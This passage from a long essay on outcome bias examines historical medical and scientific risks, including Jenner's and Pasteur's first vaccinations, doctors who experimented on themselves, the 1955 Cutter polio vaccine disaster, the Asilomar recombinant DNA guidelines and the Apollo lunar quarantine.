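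Phipps's result was better evidence than Home thought. Suppose 1 child in 20 failed to react to smallpox inoculation even without cowpox. The boy's resistance would then be 20 times as likely if cowpox worked as if it did nothing. Unlike the harmless result at Trinity, his resistance would have surprised most people.

Home's demand was still sensible. One child might have been a lucky exception, but if 30 children had all resisted smallpox, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 10%. Testing 30 children after six weeks would not have shown that the protection was permanent, however. Arthur Boylston thinks the refusal saved Jenner's reputation, because the paper also contained speculations that would have been ridiculed.

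Jenner vaccinated more people in 1798 and showed that cowpox still worked after passing from arm to arm. He published the *Inquiry* himself that year, when he had tested only three of his vaccinated patients with smallpox. According to the older biographical article *Edward Jenner*, he spent three months in London without finding anyone willing to be vaccinated.

Woodville then tried cowpox on about 500 patients at his hospital. One died, and he concluded that it was little safer than inoculation. But at his own inoculation death rate of one in 600 to 800, there was about an even chance of at least one death among 500 patients, so one death could hardly distinguish the two methods. Many of his patients also developed a rash like smallpox, probably because the hospital had contaminated his vaccine. Woodville later admitted that the staff had told patients they were getting the familiar inoculation,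 because they would have refused cowpox.

If we ignore how it turned out, Jenner's experiment was a reasonable risk for Phipps, but his claim of lifelong protection went far beyond his evidence. Woodville's deception looks worse than either, although it is far less famous. The eradication of smallpox in the 1970s makes Jenner look right about everything and Home's doubts look foolish. It shows that vaccination worked, but not that one boy and a few farm workers were enough to prove it in 1797.

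### Pasteur and Joseph Meister

On 6 July 1885 the French chemist Louis Pasteur gave a new rabies treatment to Joseph Meister, a nine-year-old boy who had been badly bitten by a dog two days earlier. According to the review *Developments in Rabies Vaccines*, Meister received 13 injections over 11 days. Each contained spinal cord from a rabbit that had died of rabies. Drying weakened the virus in the cord, and each injection was stronger than the last. The treatment could work after a bite because rabies usually takes weeks to reach the brain, which leaves time to build immunity.

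Meister's death was far from certain, although Pasteur wrote that it had seemed inevitable. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but *Misconduct in science and medicine* (2025) gives the chance of developing it after a bite from a rabid dog as 16%. Meister's wounds were severe, so his risk may have been higher, but nobody tested the dog for rabies.

If the dog was rabid and the 16% applied to Meister, a treatment that prevented three quarters of cases would have cut his risk by 12 percentage points. The treatment was worth having only if the injections killed fewer than 12 patients in 100. If there was an even chance that the dog was rabid, that limit fell to 6 in 100. Émile Roux, Pasteur's closest collaborator, feared that the injections might give the disease to a boy who did not have it.

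Roux had thought of drying the spinal cords, but he refused to take part in the treatment, and the physician Joseph Grancher supervised it instead. *A Pictorial Human Case of "Furious Rabies"* (Rupprecht and Jackson, 2025) corrects a recent claim in a medical journal that Roux gave the first injection.

The historian Gerald Geison studied Pasteur's laboratory notebooks for his 1995 book *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur*. The biographical article *Louis Pasteur* reports Geison's finding that Pasteur treated 26 dogs between August 1884 and May 1885 after rabid dogs had bitten them. He used three methods, none of which was the one he used on Meister, and 62% of the dogs survived. That figure also means little unless we know how many of the dogs would have survived untreated.

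Geison also found that Meister was not the first patient. On 2 May 1885 a 61-year-old man named Girard had received the vaccine in a Paris hospital. The year before, Pasteur had asked the emperor of Brazil to let him try it on condemned prisoners in exchange for sparing their lives, much as London doctors had done with inoculation at Newgate.

The biochemist Max Perutz attacked Geison's book in 1995 and defended Pasteur's conduct. Pasteur did have some relevant evidence. *Four Thousand Years of Concepts Relating to Rabies in Animals and Humans* notes that in 1884 his team had reported that dogs vaccinated before exposure survived. In the weeks before Meister arrived, Pasteur had also begun giving the new sequence of injections to healthy dogs, but he had not finished those tests. This evidence gave him reason to hope that the injections would protect the boy, but it did not show that they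 worked after a bite.

Meister survived, and his survival made the treatment famous. Yet if the vaccine had been harmless but useless, he would still have had an 84% chance of surviving. Someone who thought it equally likely to be useless or perfect should have raised their estimate of the chance that it was perfect from 50% to only 54%. Even if his wounds carried a 50% risk of rabies, that estimate should have risen to only 67%.

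Results from more patients made a better case for Pasteur's treatment. By late 1886 he had treated more than 2,000 people and reported that fewer than 1 in 100 had died. Even if rabid dogs had bitten only a quarter of them, a 16% risk of death from those bites would have meant about 80 deaths without treatment, or 4 in 100 patients.

Some of Pasteur's patients died, including ten-year-old Louise Pelletier, who reached him more than a month after a dog had bitten her, when the treatment had little chance of working. He treated her anyway, and his opponents used her death against him. Refusing her would have protected his record, so a doctor who expected the public to judge him by results had a reason to turn away the patients in most danger.

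In October 1886 a dog bit 12-year-old Jules Rouyer, who died some weeks after Pasteur's treatment. Pasteur's nephew and assistant, Adrien Loir, later wrote that rabbits developed rabies after Roux injected them with tissue from the boy's brain, but that the official medical expert gave another cause of death. If Loir was right, the public never learned of a failure that could have been better evidence about the vaccine's safety than Meister's survival was.

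Whatever the outcome, treating Meister was defensible if Pasteur honestly thought the boy likely to die, but his evidence was weaker than he let people believe. He could have learned more about the danger by trying the treatment on himself first. He had told a friend that spring that he was inclined to do so, but he never did. The Austrian doctor Emmerich Ullmann injected himself with the vaccine several times in 1885 and stayed well. An earlier test of this kind could have partly answered Roux's fear, but it would not have shown whether the treatment worked after a bite.

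### Doctors who went first

Other doctors did test dangerous ideas on themselves. In the table, the alternative is what each could have done instead.

| Doctor | What people knew | Alternative | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Carrión, Peru, 1885 | Some doctors suspected that a skin disease, verruga, and the deadly Oroya fever were the same illness. | Keep observing patients | He caught Oroya fever and died. |
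| Max von Pettenkofer, Germany, 1892 | Robert Koch had identified a bacterium as the cause of cholera. | Compare outbreaks in different places | He had a mild illness. |
| Jesse Lazear, Cuba, 1900 | The Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay had long argued that mosquitoes spread yellow fever. | Wait for other volunteers | He died of yellow fever. |
| Werner Forssmann, Germany, 1929 | Physiologists had passed tubes into the hearts of living horses. | Do more tests on animals | He was unharmed. |
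| Barry Marshall, Australia, 1984 | Bacteria were common in inflamed stomachs, and antibiotics could kill them. | Treat patients with antibiotics and compare results | He developed stomach inflammation and recovered. |

Forssmann pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm into his heart and took an X-ray to prove it. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (2026) notes that his employer dismissed him and that he shared a Nobel Prize in 1956. The X-ray proved that the procedure was possible, but his surviving one trial unharmed was little evidence that it was safe.

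Marshall's experiment had a better design, because if he was right he would get an illness that healthy people rarely develop within days. He swallowed a culture of the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori*, and his stomach became inflamed. This was good evidence that the bacterium causes inflammation, though not, by itself, that it causes ulcers. He won a Nobel Prize in 2005. The danger was greater than his quick recovery suggests. When Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, repeated the experiment in 1987, his infection lasted three years.

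Pettenkofer did not believe, as Koch did, that the cholera bacterium alone could cause serious disease. Koch's view supported quarantine, which Pettenkofer opposed. *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) recounts that Pettenkofer's students offered to drink the culture for him, but he refused and drank it himself. His mild illness proved little, because many people who swallow the bacterium never become seriously ill. Rudolf Emmerich, another German doctor who drank a culture that year, had severe cholera.

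If we ignore the results, Marshall took the best bet of the five, since he expected a treatable illness and learned a lot from it. Carrión and Lazear faced much more danger, especially if their ideas were right. According to *Daniel Carrion's experiment*, Carrión wanted to record the first symptoms of verruga. He caught Oroya fever instead, which showed that the two conditions had the same cause. According to Radhakrishnan's *Self-experimentation*, the police briefly arrested for murder the doctor who had helped him. They would hardly have done so if Carrión had lived.

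Lazear belonged to an American army commission whose members, as Hurley quotes them, had pledged to accept the risk "that necessity compelled them to impose on others". Two of his colleagues, James Carroll and Aristides Agramonte, also let infected mosquitoes bite them. Carroll became severely ill but recovered, and Agramonte stayed well. There is little reason to rank the three men's courage or judgment by their actions alone, but Lazear became a martyr and few people remember Agramonte.

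Clara Maass, a nurse, volunteered for further mosquito bites in Cuba in 1901 and died. The public was angry and the experiments on people stopped, although they had been just as dangerous before her death.

### Counting self-experiments

The cardiologist Allen Weisse collected 465 cases of self-experimentation from the past two centuries. Futterman reports that 89% of them supported the experimenter's hypothesis. Weisse identified eight people who died as a direct result of their experiments, or about 1 in 58. Brabin and Brabin looked only at infections and found about 180 self-experiments between 1767 and 2022. The deaths they mention add up to 11, or about 1 in 16, including those of Carrión, Lazear and Maass.

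Both lists cover only the experiments that somebody recorded. Suppose there were really 1,000 experiments, of which 500 supported the hypothesis, 450 failed without serious harm and 50 killed the experimenter. If nine tenths of the successes, a tenth of the harmless failures and three tenths of the deaths were recorded, a historian would find 450 successes among 510 cases. The success rate would look like 88% instead of 50%, and the death rate like 3% instead of 5%. These proportions are invented, and a dramatic death may be more likely to be recorded than a dull success. But they show that a figure like Weisse's could arise even if the true success rate were much lower.

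A result can also support a wrong hypothesis. In 1835 the French doctor Antoine Clot put pus from a plague patient into cuts in his skin and stayed well. He took this as evidence that plague was not contagious, and his influence helped persuade England and Australia to abolish plague quarantines in 1841. Clot risked only his own life in the experiment, but his conclusion also put travellers and people in ports at risk.

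The French doctor Charles Nicolle, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on typhus, exposed himself to infected lice and serum from recovered patients in 1916. He remained well, but when he repeated the experiment on children, they became infected. Children may react differently from adults, so a doctor who stays well after experimenting on himself can be falsely reassured about the risk to others.

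### Consent and the position of the patient

Pasteur's and Jenner's patients were too young to consent. A doctor who experiments on himself usually understands the danger, chooses to face it and does not force anyone else to be a subject, which is a strong reason to treat his risk differently from a child's. Even so, in 1886 the *Medical Record* objected, in a note reprinted as *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, that a man who infects himself with an unknown disease is "a fool, albeit a noble one".

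After the Second World War, the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg drew up a code for experiments on people. It forbids experiments likely to kill or disable someone, except perhaps where the doctors are also subjects. According to Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, the lawyer George Annas explains that the prosecutors needed a rule that would not also condemn the American yellow fever experiments. Annas rejects the exception because a researcher's willingness to take a deadly risk does not make it right to impose that risk on others.

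In the 1980s the French immunologist Daniel Zagury injected himself with an experimental AIDS vaccine, then soon gave it to a small group of children in Zaire. The Daily Herald reports that three adults who later received the vaccine died. Testing it on himself could show whether it made one healthy man ill at once, but it did not mean the children had consented.

Children cannot consent to ordinary medicine either, so whoever decides for them has to ask whether the risk serves the child. Phipps and Meister could both expect to benefit. A healthy child whom Pasteur had injected purely to test the vaccine would have had a much stronger complaint, even if the injections had done no harm.

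A patient who is already facing death has less to lose, so a treatment too dangerous for a healthy person can be a good bet. Whether it is depends heavily on how likely death is without the treatment. A doctor who says that death is certain when the chance is 16% makes almost any gamble look acceptable, and the patient or parent cannot easily check. Illness also does not justify withholding a better treatment. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 troubling experiments, including one in which researchers withheld an effective drug from 157 typhoid patients, 23 of whom died as a result. He insisted that an experiment is ethical or unethical when it begins, and that its results cannot change this.

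Pugh and colleagues doubt that desperation makes consent invalid. They discuss the virologist Beata Halassy, who had recurrent breast cancer and injected her tumour with two viruses she had grown in her laboratory. She knew the field and had few good alternatives, and her cancer doctors monitored her. The tumour shrank within two months, surgeons removed it, and she was still in remission 45 months later. Pugh and colleagues judge the risk by the evidence available beforehand and consider whether she could have reduced it. They note that she did not explain why she used laboratory-grade rather than clinical-grade viruses, but still think the risk was plausibly reasonable.

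Her recovery is also hard to interpret, because she had surgery and further standard treatment after the injections. The shrinkage before surgery is better evidence that the viruses worked, though one case gives little information about how often they would harm other patients. Journals at first refused to publish the case, partly for fear that other patients would copy her. Pugh and colleagues treat whether she should have done the experiment and whether a journal should publish it as separate questions. They note that even a reckless experiment can produce knowledge valuable enough to publish, so a journal can publish the result without approving of the risk.

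## When a success does not carry over: the polio vaccine and the Cutter incident

After a risky experiment succeeds, others usually repeat it on a larger scale with some details changed, and may cite the success to support versions that nobody has tried. In April 1955 the United States licensed a polio vaccine on the day it learned that a huge trial had succeeded. Within two weeks, some of the new vaccine was giving children polio, a viral infection that is usually mild but can cause paralysis or death.

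### Before the trial

In 1935 two American teams gave experimental polio vaccines to thousands of children. John Kolmer used weakened live virus. James Leake of the US Public Health Service described nine cases of polio that Kolmer's vaccine seemed to have caused. Maurice Brodie and William Park inactivated their virus with formaldehyde. They found that too much treatment made the vaccine produce less immunity, so they tried to stop as soon as the virus was harmless. Doctors abandoned both vaccines. According to *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*, an essay on the 1954 trial, later researchers did not want to repeat the experience.

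Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, also used formaldehyde. He first vaccinated 43 children who were immune because they had already had polio, then non-immune children at a state school for the intellectually disabled. The tests went well. Brandt (1978), in *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity*, quotes the polio historian John Paul, who thought there might have been a "tremendous outcry" if they had gone wrong. Brandt objects that, by that standard, an experiment would be ethical if it succeeded and unethical if it failed.

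The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that paid for Salk's research, then planned a national trial. Albert Milzer, a scientist in Chicago, repeatedly found live virus when he followed Salk's method. Albert Sabin, who was developing a rival vaccine, called the trial premature. In March 1954 William Workman, head of the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control, recommended postponing it. He feared that an occasional batch might pass the tests and still "contain living virus and be unsafe for use".

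Workman had good grounds. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots that his laboratory tested had failed, and two more had failed the manufacturers' own tests. The Foundation's advisers delayed the trial for four weeks while Salk injected about 7,500 children with factory-made vaccine, without any sign of harm. The manufacturer's, Salk's and Workman's laboratories each had to test every lot, and a manufacturer had to make eleven safe lots in a row before the trial could use any of them. Even then, the advisers claimed only that any remaining danger was too small for practical tests to measure.

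### The 1954 trial

The trial began on 26 April 1954 and covered about 1.83 million children in the first three grades of school, of whom about 440,000 received vaccine. It had two designs. In the placebo areas, half of the volunteers received vaccine and half received salt water, and only the evaluation centre knew who had received which. In the observed areas, doctors vaccinated second-grade volunteers and compared them with all the first- and third-grade children. Salk opposed the placebos, writing that any child who received one and became paralysed would "do so at my hands".

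| | Placebo areas | Observed areas |
|---|---|---|
| Children fully vaccinated | 200,745 | 221,998 |
| Comparison group | 201,229 given salt water | 725,173 in first and third grades |
| Paralytic cases per 100,000 vaccinated | 16 | 17 |
| Paralytic cases per 100,000 in comparison group | 57 | 46 |
| Estimated protection against paralysis | 72% | 62% |

These figures come from *Evaluation of the 1954 Poliomyelitis Vaccine Field Trial*, published in August 1955, and they show why the placebo group was worth having. In the placebo areas, children who received no injection had 36 paralytic cases per 100,000, compared with 57 among those who received salt water. Families who volunteered differed from the others in income and attitudes, and their children were probably less likely to be immune already. The observed areas compared vaccinated volunteers with a mix of children from both kinds of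 family, so the vaccine looked weaker there.

Thomas Francis, the University of Michigan scientist who led the evaluation, announced the results on 12 April 1955. He put the vaccine's effectiveness at 80 to 90% in the placebo areas and slightly lower in the observed areas. The 72% in the table is based on every case that doctors classed as paralytic polio, including some that may have been other illnesses. Francis also found no sign that the vaccine had infected anyone.

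### What changed after the trial

On the same day, consultants meeting in Ann Arbor, Michigan, unanimously recommended licensing. Oveta Culp Hobby, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, then signed licences for six companies. Workman's laboratory released thirteen lots that day and the next, including four from Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California. By 27 April nearly five million people had received a first injection.

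This speed was possible partly because the Foundation had ordered $9 million worth of vaccine before anyone knew the results. That was a reasonable gamble, because failure would cost only money and success would provide vaccine before the summer, when polio was most common. But the companies were now making the vaccine under different conditions.

All the vaccine in the trial came from the two largest manufacturers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter and two other companies had made lots that passed the tests, but the Foundation did not use them, to limit variation between manufacturers. The trial therefore provided no direct evidence about Cutter's vaccine. The manufacturers had also removed a preservative that weakened the vaccine. Workman's laboratory considered the result "technically a different product" and asked for more data before licensing it. The companies supplied data on about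 6,000 children.

The testing rules also became looser. Manufacturers no longer had to make eleven safe lots in a row, and each lot no longer needed checks by three laboratories. Workman's laboratory released most lots after reading the manufacturers' records. Brandt writes that the laboratory made no spot checks, but the Public Health Service reported that it had completed cell-culture tests for live virus on about half of the lots and monkey tests on six.

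Salk's confidence in the process rested on the theory that formaldehyde inactivates the same proportion of the remaining virus in each equal period, so the logarithm of the amount left falls in a straight line when plotted against time. Salk, Krech and colleagues published their work on the method in *Formaldehyde treatment and safety testing of experimental poliomyelitis vaccines* (1954) while the trial was under way.

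Suppose, in round numbers, that a dose starts with a million live particles and formaldehyde destroys nine tenths of them every 12 hours. After three days, an average of one particle is left per dose, and tests on small samples begin to miss it. After another three days, only one dose in a million should contain a live particle. Nobody could check this without testing millions of doses, so the margin of safety depended on formaldehyde continuing to destroy the same fraction every 12 hours. If some of the virus lay inside clumps of cell debris, which formaldehyde penetrates slowly, that fraction would fall and much more virus would survive.

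Factory tests often found live virus after the treatment should have destroyed it all. Treanor's review of *The Cutter Incident* (2006), a book by the paediatrician Paul Offit, lists the manufacturers' incomplete understanding of the process among several causes of the disaster that followed. This was an argument failure, and the discarded lots could have revealed it, but Workman's laboratory required records only for lots that the manufacturers wanted to sell.

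Cutter had made 27 lots and thrown away nine because they contained live virus. It did not tell the government, and no rule required it to. The trial had required a company to make eleven good lots in a row. If a third of a company's lots failed, its chance of doing that would be (2/3)^11, or about 1.2%, so the trial's rule would probably have kept Cutter's vaccine off the market.

### Bernice Eddy's monkeys

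In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a virologist in Workman's laboratory, injected monkeys with vaccine from Cutter, and some became paralysed. She reported this to her superiors, but the government still licensed the company. By later accounts, nobody told the consultants in Ann Arbor, and her superiors took her off polio work. The Public Health Service's published calendar for the months before licensing covers factory inspections and the preservative but has no entry for the paralysed monkeys.

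Eddy's finding matters for judging the officials because she made it before any child fell ill. They also had evidence from six production lots, submitted before licensing, that had passed full tests in monkeys and cell cultures, so an official could have believed that the companies had solved the problem. But Workman had warned that a lot could pass the tests and still be dangerous, so he had less excuse than most for trusting six good results.

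### The Cutter cases

On 25 April 1955 the Public Health Service heard about a vaccinated child in Chicago who had become paralysed, and the next day it learned of five more cases in California. All six children had received Cutter's vaccine. The Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, had no power to order a recall, so he asked Cutter to recall the vaccine. The company agreed and alerted its distributors within an hour.

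Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of the first 55 Cutter cases with complete records, as it usually did in monkeys injected with live virus. The table gives two counts, one from *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, by Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, and a later one from *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page.

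| | Vaccinated | Family contacts | Community contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases counted by October 1955 | 79 | 105 | 20 | 204 |
| Paralytic cases among these | 61 | 80 | 17 | 158 |
| Deaths among these | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Cases in the later count | 94 | 126 | 40 | 260 |

Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, likewise attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine. Other totals are far larger because they include mild illness that doctors never diagnosed as polio. The publisher's summary of Offit's *The Cutter incident* (2007) reports that 200,000 people were injected with live virus, and that 70,000 people fell ill, 200 were permanently paralysed and 10 died. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives about 120,000 contaminated doses and at least 220,000 people exposed, of whom 100,000 were household contacts. The summary's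 200,000 may therefore include people who caught the virus from a vaccinated child.

In both detailed counts, most of the patients had not received the vaccine. They were like people who caught smallpox from an inoculated neighbour. Parents had agreed to vaccinate their own children, but nobody had asked the neighbours whether they accepted the risk.

The danger varied greatly between lots. Two lots used in Idaho went to about 44,000 children and caused 67 known cases, 21 of them in vaccinated children. That rate, 152 cases per 100,000 injections, was twice the rate of polio in the 1954 placebo group over the whole study period. Some other Cutter lots had no known cases. A lot either contains live virus or doesn't, so a trial's evidence about contamination depends more on how many lots it covers than on how many children it includes.

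Cutter's vaccine may not have been the only one that caused polio. In *The Wyeth Problem*, a report marked "not for publication", Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1955) examined polio cases linked to vaccine from another manufacturer, Wyeth. Their published article says that one Wyeth lot raised strong suspicion, although repeated tests found no live virus in it.

### Suspension and new rules

At the end of April, government advisers unanimously supported continuing to use the other companies' vaccine. On 2 May one of the advisers, the virologist John Enders, wrote that he regretted his approval, because any manufacturer's vaccine might contain live virus. Scheele recommended suspending all vaccination on 7 May. On 13 May the government began to clear vaccine again, starting with Parke Davis.

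The new rules required larger and more uniform samples, and more tests at two critical stages of manufacture. The government made these standards mandatory, sent scientists into the factories and began to consider each company's consecutive lots together. It also replaced Workman's laboratory with a larger division. By late 1955 Langmuir and colleagues had found no evidence against any lot released under the new standards.

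### No negligence, but liable

The family of Anne Gottsdanker, a Californian child paralysed by the vaccine, sued Cutter. The trial opened in Oakland on 22 November 1957, according to *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine* (Offit, 2006). In January 1958 the jury decided that Cutter had not been negligent but still owed compensation, because a seller implicitly promises that its product is safe to use.

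Negligence is a judgment about conduct, so it should depend on what the company knew. The implied promise is about the product, so the company can break it without having made a bad decision. There are reasons to make a manufacturer pay even then, since it profits from the sales and can spread the cost among its customers. But the nine discarded lots cast doubt on the finding about negligence. According to *The Cutter Incident*, a page on the publishing platform Scalar, the ruling led to a wave of lawsuits. The summary of Offit's book says the ruling also discouraged companies from making vaccines.

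### Why people remember a triumph

The vaccine did work. Langmuir and colleagues reported that in upstate New York in 1955, paralytic polio struck 4 in 100,000 vaccinated children and 21 in 100,000 unvaccinated ones. This comparison was not randomised, unlike the placebo trial, but the gap is large. The Cutter cases were also few compared with the paralysis that polio had caused every summer.

The public also heard about the vaccine's success before its problems. A newsreel quoted in Gavi's *A 'new medical age'* announced a "historic victory" on 12 April, two weeks before the recall. Some later accounts make the evidence look stronger than it was. *Fool's-gold science* (2025) describes a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of nearly two million children, although fewer than half of them lived in the placebo areas. It also mentions a "meticulous review" by health authorities. That fairly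 describes Francis's evaluation, but the consultants who recommended the licences met for only part of a day.

The name "Cutter incident" puts the blame on one company, much as the lithium-7 story gave Castle Bravo a single cause. But all the manufacturers had trouble with the process. TIME's *Cutter Verdict* reported in 1955 that the Public Health Service had also found fault with its own safety tests.

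### Judging the trial, the licence and the release

Given what people knew in April 1954, the trial was a good bet. By the rule of three, Salk's tests on 7,500 children could rule out only risks above about 40 in 100,000, which is roughly the rate of paralytic cases that the vaccine turned out to prevent in one season. The trial's safety therefore depended heavily on the laboratory tests, which the Foundation had made strict. But the Foundation got parents' consent with a misleading account. It removed the word "experiment" from its literature and told the public that the vaccine had already proved safe.

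The licence is harder to defend. The evidence that the vaccine worked was strong, and waiting until autumn would have left children exposed to polio for another summer. But the government could have licensed only the two companies from the trial at first, and the others once they had made a long run of safe lots. Parke Davis and Lilly supplied about 70% of the vaccine that people received that spring, so this would have delayed less than a third of the supply. Workman's laboratory had asked for new evidence about the missing preservative, but it did not require a new trial of the other companies' vaccine.

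Releasing the lots based mostly on the manufacturers' records was the worst of the three decisions, and would have been a poor one even if no child had fallen ill. Victor Haas, a senior government scientist, argued that more testing and inspection would not have prevented the disaster. Brandt doubts this because closer scrutiny would have exposed the companies' difficulties. Even without more tests, officials could have asked each manufacturer how many lots it had thrown away.

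Cutter already knew that nine of its lots, a third of the total, had failed its tests. Dillon and Tinsley found that people treat near misses as successes, and Cutter's managers may similarly have seen each discarded lot as proof that their tests worked. But the tests could still have missed other bad lots, and Cutter sold the rest of its vaccine without telling Salk or the government about the failures.

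## Precautions against harms that never came: recombinant DNA, lunar quarantine and GPT-2

The strict testing rules of the 1954 polio trial probably protected children from live virus. Because the trial went well, few people had reason to notice this protection, and officials relaxed the rules when they licensed the vaccine.

Outcome bias usually makes gamblers look wiser than they were, but it also leads people to judge caution too harshly. People who take a precaution are like the man in Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment who took a certain $200 instead of gambling. The precaution's drawbacks are certain, and if no harm follows, people see only those drawbacks.

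### Three kinds of precaution

Some precautions are unjustified when they are taken, because they cost more than the expected loss they could remove. Others are justified but turn out not to be needed, like Kelman's umbrella on a day that stays dry. Still others are justified and prevent the harm, as the polio trial's testing rules probably did. In all three cases people see only that nothing bad happened, so the value of a precaution that worked is hidden.

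Suppose officials receive 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, and each harm would cost $100 million. For each warning, they can buy a $3 million precaution that has an 80% chance of preventing the harm. If they do nothing, they can expect ten harms and a loss of $1 billion. If they always take the precaution, they spend $300 million and can expect two harms costing $200 million. The total is $500 million, so always taking the precaution is clearly the better policy.

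The precaution will still look wasteful. Of the 98 warnings that end without harm, 90 are false alarms, and in only 8 did the precaution prevent harm. A critic who calls the precaution pointless after each harmless ending will be right about what happened 92% of the time, but anyone who follows the critic's advice will lose twice as much money.

Telling the three kinds apart requires evidence other than the outcome. Scientists can study the danger directly, compare places that took the precaution with places that did not, or lift the precaution gradually and watch for harm. Whether the precaution was justified depends on what people knew when they adopted it.

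### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment. Within three years other biologists had found easy ways to join DNA from different species, and they called the product recombinant DNA.

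In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, published a letter in leading journals. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that science would lose some worthwhile experiments because of the pause.

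Researchers did stop their recombinant DNA work, and on 24 February 1975 about 150 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, as Greenfieldboyce (2025) recounts in *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their safeguards to the estimated danger. They wanted researchers to use sealed rooms and cabinets, as well as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory.

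The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous. They applied only to institutions that took federal money, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

Scientists at a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, then concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ by accident. A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into that strain and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. Between 1979 and the early 1980s the NIH relaxed its rules in steps until most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care.

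Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he already wanted the restrictions lifted, arguing that nobody could measure the risk. He later regretted signing and called the biohazard a "canard". Dismissing the danger only because no disaster followed would be outcome bias, but Watson had objected in 1975, before the result was known, and his objection was reasonable. Laboratories were already handling viruses known to cause disease, often with fewer safeguards than the new rules required for dangers that were only hypothetical.

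The recombinant DNA guidelines hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the gene for human insulin had to work at Porton Down, a high-security laboratory in England, because the experiment required the strictest level of containment. The team later found that rat DNA had contaminated its samples. A rival group working with Genentech built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict, and got bacteria to make human insulin first. The restriction therefore mainly set back one team of scientists, and patients may not have waited much longer for the drug.

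Berg and other defenders replied that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months, and in 1977 members of Congress proposed bills to regulate the field, but none passed. Defenders think the laws would have been harsher without the guidelines. Critics answer that the scientists' own warnings had frightened the politicians. There is no clean comparison between cities or countries that could settle this.

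The later record is better evidence about the danger. Laboratories have run a vast number of such experiments since the NIH relaxed its rules, and none has caused an epidemic. If strict containment had been preventing a common danger, accidents should have become more frequent once it ended. The restrictions on ordinary cloning were therefore mostly unnecessary, and those that lasted into the late 1970s became harder to justify as the test results came in.

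The seven-month pause is easier to defend. Little was lost by waiting, the people who knew the field best had no data on how the new organisms would behave, and an organism that spread could not be contained again. The pause was probably justified but not needed. Watson was right about the danger, but that does not show he had better grounds than Berg in July 1974, when both signed the letter.

### What people reconsidered in 2025

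About 300 people attended "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Many were young researchers born after 1975. Hardly any of the published reassessments repeat Watson's complaint that the scientists had been too cautious. The more common criticism is that they defined the question too narrowly.

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is less its specific rules than the model of scientists regulating themselves. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who complained that the meeting left out human genetic intervention and possible abuses. He wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends". The good outcome does not refute this objection, because the 1975 safeguards addressed only laboratory accidents.

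The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 so few people did recombinant DNA research that they could keep it more or less "under control". The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he thinks the stakes are much higher. He has come to believe that researchers alone should not decide. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books), by a historian who took part, describes debates in 2025 about biological warfare.

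People now treat the 1975 Asilomar meeting as a general precedent. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that gene editing and artificial intelligence have each led people to ask whether they face another "Asilomar moment". Asilomar's harmless aftermath does not show that the next warning is exaggerated. It also does not show that self-regulation would contain a more dangerous technology, because the danger from recombinant DNA was probably small.

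### Quarantining the Moon

Before anyone had been to the Moon, nobody could be sure it was lifeless. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth, according to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001). Estimates at the time were mostly given in words like these rather than numbers. Scientific American reports that scientists thought lunar life unlikely even before the first landing, but took precautions because the consequences could be catastrophic.

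When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, NASA quarantined the three astronauts until 21 days after their exposure to the Moon. It also quarantined the rocks and the spacecraft, and scientists at its new Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston tested lunar material on living things. The astronauts stayed well, and the tests found no life. NASA repeated the quarantine after Apollo 12 and Apollo 14, the next two missions to land on the Moon.

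Officials disagreed about when to end the lunar quarantine. In January 1970, after two landings, the committee of government agencies that oversaw it advised NASA to stop isolating the crews but keep examining the samples. A month later, according to a National Academies timeline, the Academy's Space Science Board found no reason to end the quarantine. NASA dropped it in May 1971, before Apollo 15.

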